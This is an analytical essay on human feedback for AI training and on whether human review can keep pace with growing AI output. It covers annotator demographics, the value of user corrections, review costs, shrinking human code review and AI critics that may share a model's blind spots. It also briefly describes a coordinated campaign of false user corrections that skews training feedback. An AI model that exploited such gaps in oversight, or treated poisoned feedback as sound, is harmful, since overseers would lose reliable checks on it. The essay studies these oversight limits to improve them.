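Some specialists live outside rich countries. Wang and colleagues report that people in India made up 19.9% of the coding annotators in the companion dataset of comparisons, but only 2.8% of the annotators for general requests.

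AI systems need feedback from specialists, who are the most likely to notice a wrong dose or a missing legal exception, but feedback from specialists alone reflects a narrow range of views on everything else. A cardiologist can tell whether an answer gives the right dose but has no special authority over whether it should comfort a patient in religious language.

A laboratory also decides which answers its specialists review and what happens to their objections. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say restrictive non-disclosure agreements make data workers afraid to speak up. A specialist who finds a serious fault may therefore be able to report it to the company but not to the public.

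### People who write little or no English

HelpSteer3's annotators came from over 80 countries, but all had to write in English. About one critique in five concerned a multilingual request. An annotator criticising a Korean answer therefore needed Korean to judge it and English to explain what was wrong.

Critiques for multilingual requests averaged 339 characters, compared with 438 for general requests. Wang and colleagues think these requests were simpler and needed less fact-checking. Writing in a second language could also have shortened the critiques, and the averages can't separate the two explanations.

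Community Alignment had the same restriction. Two-thirds of its comparisons were in languages other than English, but the instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor's staff could check them. Zhang and colleagues at Meta warn that the results may not represent places where people don't speak English at all. They also suspect that the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education.

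Removing the writing requirement doesn't automatically bring in a wider public. For *IndoPref* (2025), native Indonesian speakers rated answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. *CARE* (2025) paid native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese $18 an hour to judge answers about their cultures, but all were international college students except five Japanese workers who had lived abroad.

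Annotators who read only a model's English answers can miss problems that appear only in another language. When the Meta researchers tested 21 models in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional values and an emphasis on economic and physical security.

### Can prose protect a minority's objection?

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a grieving person, one that draws on religious faith and one that doesn't. If 70 choose the secular reply, a standard reward model learns to score it about 0.85 points higher, because σ(0.85) is roughly 0.7. Training then pushes the chatbot towards secular replies for everyone, including the 30 who preferred the religious one.

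A laboratory can avoid losing those 30 people's preferences by keeping each annotator's clicks separate, as Community Alignment does. But the clicks won't show whether the 30 wanted the religious content or just found that reply warmer, which each of them could explain in one written sentence.

People also can't click on an answer they aren't shown. The 21 models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of the people surveyed. When the researchers sampled four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking a model for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Offering more varied answers can therefore reveal some minority preferences without asking anyone to write.

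Several projects have asked the public for written input as well as choices. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered views on Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, and turned them into written principles for training a model. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects. They ranked four answers to each request, explained their rankings, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

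The written explanations helped OpenAI revise the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. In one procedure, a researcher proposed changes after studying the feedback, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, so they had no say in how the company interpreted their objections.

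*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the criteria from this project, about 15,000 for 986 requests. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion for it was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless asked, while another was to include relevant Islamic context. Both are in the full dataset, but neither is in the shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request.

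Even in the full dataset, the scoring rule determines how much a lone objection counts:

weight of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

Only the author of a new criterion rated it, so its weight is 10 if the author gives it the maximum rating of 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 10 has a weight of 20, only twice as much. This weighting lets an isolated objection count, but also gives one eccentric participant considerable influence.

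Written feedback can include an objection only if a contributor thinks of it. On average, about 17 people contributed to each request. If 5% of the public held a particular objection, a random group of 17 would have a 58% chance of including at least one person who held it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 people. Both figures assume that everyone with the objection writes it down clearly, but Hitzig and colleagues note that participants differed in how well they could express what they wanted.

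Laboratories can't easily replace the missing people with AI. In the Amazon experiment with spoken explanations, He and colleagues found that models had more trouble predicting the judgements of annotators who often disagreed with the majority.

Asking people for reasons doesn't help a project reach those it would otherwise miss. In an update on its grants for democratic input to AI, OpenAI reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A project can therefore collect thousands of thoughtful explanations and still hear too little from people who distrust AI or rarely go online.

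### Users who already correct chatbots

Users write feedback without being paid, showing credentials or passing an English test. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat, and in 26.5% of them the user retried a request and gave feedback on the previous answer. After the fifth turn of a conversation, that share was 83%. These messages averaged 272 characters, about 60% of the length of a HelpSteer3 critique.

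Researchers disagree about how useful these replies are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that a strong model revising an answer with the user's feedback didn't necessarily beat one writing an answer from scratch. Training on the feedback improved results on one chatbot test but not on a harder one.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that earlier tests had overlooked the benefit. They took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and used Gemini 3 Flash to introduce four kinds of error, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition. This produced 2,000 faulty answers, each with simulated feedback that explained the fix.

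They also collected 1,000 examples of real feedback from public conversations. They excluded feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A model classified 48% of the real feedback as applicable to anyone asking the same question.

Two models then revised each answer with and without the feedback, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

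| Problems and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%. For that model, feedback that named the problem without a solution produced about half the benefit of the full explanation. Saying only that the answer was wrong produced a third.

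An AI judge often missed these improvements when it compared two revisions directly. Among real complaints where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in just 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's. Models were also worse at judging corrections to errors they couldn't fix unaided. User feedback may therefore be most valuable on problems where an AI judge is least able to recognise that it helped.

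The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong, because people checking whether a revision had worked agreed well with the AI judge (kappa 0.81), but agreement was much lower for real complaints (kappa 0.24). The test also favoured feedback, since it asked whether a revision had done what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had seen the user's reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

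Jin and colleagues at Meta did train one. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answers in light of users' replies, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons, a model trained on rewrites made without the replies won 46.3%, and one trained on rewrites made with them won 52.0%. Training without the replies therefore produced over two-thirds of the gain. On two standard tests, the replies made almost no difference. If AI judges do miss corrections that depend on feedback, these results may understate what the replies contributed.

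The Meta experiment also supports drawing on many people. Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

### Who replies, and on what terms?

Users who give feedback aren't a representative sample. In WildChat, only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them say so, while 25% of the 200 dissatisfied users complain. The developer receives 8 compliments and 50 complaints, so 86% of the feedback is negative even though 80% of users are satisfied.

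*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings. In tests with simulated bias, the correction estimated true average quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points. It can make an average more accurate, but it can't recover the objections of someone who gave up on the chatbot. Language can narrow the sample further. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only English conversations because their annotators had to check them.

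Consent is less clear for users than for annotators. An annotator accepts a paid task knowing that someone will use the feedback. A user who writes "you forgot to tell me to soak them" may only want a better chickpea recipe. Agreeing to general terms at sign-up is weak evidence that the user wants to help train the next model. Some users might decline if asked clearly for permission, but Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback if they know that models learn from it.

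Written replies also reveal more about the user than a thumbs-up does. Someone correcting medical advice may mention an illness, and a long history of such messages can identify a person even without a name. Jin and colleagues summarise each user's preferences from past conversations, which makes answers more personal but creates a profile that needs protecting. Community Alignment's annotators were told to leave out personal information, but people asking a chatbot for help often have to include it.

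Training on replies could also let outsiders manipulate a model. If an obscure subject attracts 40 honest corrections a month and a group uses 60 accounts to send the same false one, the false correction makes up 60% of that month's feedback. Filtering would help, and the Meta experiment needed it even without an attack. The gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with a quality filter and 2.5 without. But the researchers count feedback that conflicts with "common expectations" as noise, so a filter strict enough to stop a coordinated campaign might also remove a sincere minority view.

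### What can different organisations buy?

No published budgets appear to show what different organisations get for the same money, so the following example is hypothetical. Each organisation has $100,000. A comparison takes 61.5 seconds and a critique takes 182.5 seconds, as in the Reddit experiment. The same people do both tasks, and nobody checks the results.

- A frontier laboratory already has a vendor. It hires specialists who earn $60 an hour and pays the vendor $1.55 for each dollar they receive.
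- A university group spends $20,000 on recruitment and software, then pays students $18 an hour, as in *CARE*.
- A public regulator spends $30,000 on procurement and security, then hires the same specialists as the laboratory at the same price.

| Organisation | Cost per hour of work | Comparisons | or critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | $93 | 62,900 | 21,200 |
| University group | $18 | 260,200 | 87,700 |
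| Public regulator | $93 | 44,100 | 14,800 |

The university gets the most feedback because students' wages are low, but students can't replace doctors or experienced programmers. If it could hire the $60 specialists directly, it would get about 26,300 critiques, still more than the laboratory gets, because it wouldn't pay a vendor's margin. But finding those specialists would probably cost more than $20,000.

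All these numbers fall sharply when graders assess professional work. If each grading took 109 minutes, as in GDPval, the laboratory could afford about 590 gradings and the regulator about 410.

A critique therefore needn't cost a small organisation more than it costs a laboratory. The laboratory's advantages are a far larger total budget and access to users. If its chatbot received a million messages a day and users behaved as they did in WildChat, about 265,000 of those messages would contain feedback. If 48% of that feedback applied to other users, the laboratory would collect 127,000 useful replies a day, six times the number of critiques it could buy with the $100,000. Many of these replies would be too short or confused to match a specialist's critique, but the laboratory wouldn't pay anyone to write them.

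University researchers can study public collections such as WildChat, but they usually can't release a retrained model to millions of people and see whether the complaints stop. A regulator typically has no chatbot of its own and doesn't train models, so the break-even ratio is little help in deciding what to buy. It needs evidence it can publish and defend. Thousands of clicks could show that the public prefers one system's answers to another's, but a company ordered to fix a fault would need to know what the fault was. A regulator could therefore spend part of its money on a representative survey of choices in people's own languages, and the rest on written reasons from specialists and from people who disagreed with the majority.

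## Can human oversight keep up with the amount of AI output?

People can keep up with AI output if they only need to estimate how often a system fails, because the sample they need doesn't grow with the number of outputs. The work of catching every failure grows as fast as the output does, so people can't keep up with it. At one software company that researchers followed for more than two years, AI now reviews a larger share of code changes than people do.

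### Reviewer hours

The time that oversight takes is

reviewer hours = outputs × share reviewed × minutes per review / 60.

Suppose a chatbot produces a million answers a day and people review 1% of them, or 10,000. The table compares one-minute clicks with critiques that take 50 minutes, about as long as OpenAI's contractors spent on each code review in the CriticGPT experiment. It assumes eight-hour shifts every day of the year and pay of $50 an hour.

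| | One-minute click | Fifty-minute critique |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours a day | 167 | 8,333 |
| Full-time reviewers | 21 | 1,040 |
| Pay per year | $3 million | $152 million |

Critiques would cost more in practice. The laboratory would need about 1,460 employees working five days a week to have 1,040 at work every day. If a colleague spent ten minutes checking each critique, the checking multiplier would rise to 1.2 and the pay to $183 million. A vendor that charges $1.55 for each dollar of pay would bring the total to $283 million.

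The number of outputs is also rising quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or 14 billion a year at that pace.

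Commits are a crude measure of output, since a commit may change only one line. But if the chatbot's answers also increased fourteenfold, reviewing 1% of them would take 14,600 people on shift and cost $2.1 billion a year. With the original 1,040 reviewers, the share reviewed would fall to 0.07%.

### Estimating failures and catching them

Reviewing 0.07% of answers may be enough to estimate how often the chatbot fails. If 1% of all answers are bad, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all good is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if reviewers check 300 random answers and find no failures, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

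This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so 300 reviews are as informative about a billion answers as about a million. At 50 minutes each, the reviews take 250 hours and cost $12,500.

Showing that the failure rate is below p takes roughly 3/p reviews with no failures, which means 3,000 reviews for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. A laboratory may also want separate estimates for each subject or language, since the failure rate could be low on average but high for Korean medical advice. Three hundred critiques in each of 50 categories would cost $625,000, and the laboratory would have to repeat them for each new model. These costs grow with the number of categories and models, but not with the number of users.

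Catching every failure is far more expensive. If 1% of answers fail, that is 10,000 bad answers a day, and reviewers who read a random 1% of all answers will see only about 100 of them. Writing a critique of every answer would cost $15.2 billion a year. Even a one-minute click on each answer would take 2,080 people on shift and cost $304 million a year.

The 10,000 daily critiques in the example are therefore more than an estimate usually needs, but far too few to catch most failures. Sending people the riskiest answers first would catch more failures, but the number of risky answers also grows with output. Full review makes most sense where nobody can undo the harm. If a model gives the wrong cooking time for chickpeas, a developer can correct it after it has spoiled a few dinners, but someone needs to catch a wrong drug dose before a patient takes it.

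Users do some of the checking themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. These follow-ups included requests for clarification and revision as well as checks.

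Leaving the checking to users can waste time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that each new reader of a scientific work has to check it again. If 500 people each spend two minutes checking the same AI-written report, the total is nearly 17 hours, enough time for 20 expert critiques.

### Does money or expertise run out first?

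A frontier laboratory would probably run short of qualified people before it ran short of money. The $152 million for critiques is about 15% of the roughly $1 billion a year that each major laboratory spends on human data, according to the estimate cited earlier. Narrow specialists are harder to find. If 1% of the daily critiques needed a paediatric cardiologist, and each cardiologist could spare three hours a week, the laboratory would need 194 of them. At $400 an hour they would cost only $12 million a year, but a fourteenfold increase in output would require about 2,700.

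Smaller organisations would run out of money first. The $100,000 budget in the earlier comparison of a laboratory, a university and a regulator would pay for about a quarter of one day's critiques.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic model of why checking may stay expensive while producing gets cheaper. In their model,

cost to verify = hourly wage × feedback delay / experience.

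The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right. It ranges from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the result. The cost of automating a task, by contrast, falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. A task is safe to automate if AI can do it for less than a person's wage and someone can check it for less than the deployer is willing to spend on checking. As AI gets cheaper, more tasks meet the first condition but not the second.

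Hiring better experts may not solve this. Suppose reviewers' speed rises in proportion to their experience, while their pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5. Someone with four times the experience then checks work four times as fast but earns eight times as much an hour, so each check costs twice as much. This result depends on pay rising faster than speed, which is an assumption of the model rather than a measurement. If speed rose faster than pay, each check would cost less with a more experienced reviewer.

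Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because people gain experience by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. Early signs of this have appeared in software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those asked, 62% said reviewing colleagues' code felt less like a chance to mentor them than it had before AI, and 19% disagreed. Experts may also reduce demand for their own skills by turning what they know into training data, like the linguist whose rubric-writing project ended once the model had caught up.

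*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) adds that organisations can't fix the shortage by paying general reviewers to check output, because they wouldn't recognise an invented drug dosage or legal citation. It recommends keeping the checking in-house. Vendors such as Mercor weaken this argument because they sell experts' time, but a doctor hired by the hour still won't know a particular hospital's patients and procedures.

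### Where checking is already the bottleneck

The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes proposed there between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times.

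| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were doing more reviewing in total. Multiplying these shares by the growth in changes suggests that about two-thirds more changes received a written human comment, even though the share that did nearly halved. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

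The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, so the thinner human review caused no sudden drop in quality. The researchers caution that this measure misses some defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so the pressure on reviewers may be lower at other companies.

Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues describe the same pressure. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of them and easier for 22%. Forty-seven percent said they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often.

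Most respondents who used AI for reviewing thought it had improved the quality and speed of their work, but they found it no easier to keep up than other respondents did. AI reviewers may still help, since the developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use them. About 9% of invited developers took part, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong feelings about the subject.

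Review coverage doesn't have to fall as AI output grows. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that changes written by AI agents were less likely to be reviewed than changes written by people, but that the gap was closing.

In science, checking can mean running an experiment, which takes much longer than reading an answer. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists put most of that time into more research, and also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

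These are scientists' own estimates, but they fit the theory in *NOVA* (2026). When checking an idea takes much more work than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many ideas people can check. Generating ten times as many hypotheses would then mostly increase the number waiting to be checked.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios below all assume that output doubles every year, from a million answers a day at the end of 2026 to 16 million at the end of 2030. That is slower than the recent growth in code. The other numbers are also assumptions, chosen to show how each arrangement would change the work.

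| Scenario | What people review each day | Time for each | Reviewer hours a day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques stay scarce and expert | 10,000 outputs | 50 minutes | 8,333 | $304 million |
| AI critics write most critiques | 160,000 AI critiques | 5 minutes | 13,333 | $360 million |
| Review moves to projects and policies | 160 projects | 8 hours | 2,880 | $105 million |

If critiques remain few and are written by experts, the laboratory keeps the same number of reviewers as in 2026 but pays them $100 an hour. They read one output in 1,600, which is enough to estimate failure rates and supply training data. Continuing to review 1% of outputs would cost $4.9 billion.

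This scenario becomes more likely if experts keep finding faults that AI critics miss, and if experiments with equal budgets show that expert critiques are worth their cost. People outperform models in RubricBench and TASTE, which suggests things are heading this way, though newer models could close the gap.

If AI critics write most of the feedback, they review all 16 million daily outputs at two cents each, which costs $117 million a year. People paid $50 an hour check 1% of the critiques. This takes 60% more human hours than the expert scenario because the AI critics write so many critiques.

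Two cents per output is an optimistic estimate. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), AI fact-checking cost more than 20 cents for an article that a cheap model wrote for about 0.1 cents. At 20 cents per output, the AI critics would cost $1.2 billion a year.

Software is already moving in this direction, with AI reviews rising from 19% to 84%. When Newman and colleagues asked developers how they used AI for reviewing, 46% said they had it generate comments and chose which to post, while 23% said they let it post comments automatically.

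The most important evidence would come from planting faults in outputs and testing whether AI critics miss the same ones as the model that wrote the output. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its outputs. If a critic misses 10% of those mistakes, 0.1% of all outputs pass review with a serious mistake. If the critic shares the model's blind spots and misses 80%, 0.8% do. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI can create false confidence.

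If review moves to whole projects and written policies, experts paid $100 an hour review 1% of projects, each made up of 1,000 outputs. They spend eight hours on each project, or about 29 seconds per output, so they can't check every detail. Instead, they have to ask whether the project solves the right problem and whether its tests would reveal a failure. Another 200 experts work full time on the policies and rubrics that AI graders apply to everything else.

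In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews had already shifted towards broader concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight reviewing activities by the time they spent on them. For AI-written code, running the program moved up by about one place on average, and writing feedback moved down by almost one. Written critiques may therefore become less common where a reviewer can test the work directly.

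*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a formal version of project review for AI laboratories. Auditors would choose a piece of research, which might include hundreds of runs by AI agents, and question the people responsible for it. Those people would have to answer without using AI, and each important aspect of the research would have to be understood by at least one of them. A failed audit would halt any release that depended on the work.

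If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, the same sampling calculation as before shows that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. These audits test whether people understand the work, so a team could pass and still have made a mistake.

An experiment would favour this scenario only if it showed that project reviewers catch planted faults about as well as people who read every output. Eight hours may not be enough for that. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that human effort grows in proportion to a project's size wherever the work involves new decisions, and that better automatic checks only lower the rate. Suppose new decisions take human time equal to 10% of a project's size, and checking takes another 5%. A 1,000-hour project would then need 150 hours of human time. Perfect automatic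 checking would cut that to 100 hours, but a project ten times as large would still need 1,000.

For software, current evidence favours combining AI critics with project review, because programs can be run and tested and developers are already adopting both methods. Expert critiques are more likely to remain important in fields such as law and research planning, where a mistake may take years to show.

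### What if reviewers can't judge the work?

An hour of review counts the same in the formula whether or not the reviewer understands what they are reading. Critics could reasonably object that paid hours will mean nothing once AI systems produce work that no reviewer can judge. The calculation can take this into account:

failures found = outputs reviewed × failure rate × chance of recognising a failure.

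If 1% of outputs fail, reviewers who check 10,000 and recognise 80% of failures will find 80. If they recognise only 10%, they will find ten in the same number of hours. Missed failures also weaken estimates of the failure rate. If reviewers recognise half of all failures, 300 reviews that find no failures show only that the rate is below about 2%, and if they recognise none, the reviews give no information about the rate.

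Laboratories can plant faults in AI output to measure how often reviewers catch them, and should report that rate alongside the hours spent on review. But people can plant only faults they can think of, so the test will overstate how well reviewers catch stranger ones.

The hours spent on oversight are still worth counting because time is already short. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. The software company's review record supports this argument. Reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, even though this was ordinary commercial code that they could presumably judge.

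Some work can also be checked by people who don't fully understand it. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples, because confirming an answer is much easier than understanding how the AI found it. Once software has verified a proof, a person mainly has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted.

No such test exists for a business strategy or a long-term safety plan. Researchers hope to supervise this kind of work through scalable oversight, a set of methods for using limited human effort to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these methods in production.

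Without a working method for checking AI output, paying for more hours of review would only produce more approvals. The Kansas Press Association's opinion article *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) recalls a problem that the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which a machine makes the practical decisions while a person remains responsible for them. A laboratory in that position could restrict what the system may do until someone finds a way to check it. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to deploy such systems anyway if the harm from failures falls on other people. They recommend making firms liable for that harm, which would give firms a reason to pay for more checking or to hold a system back.
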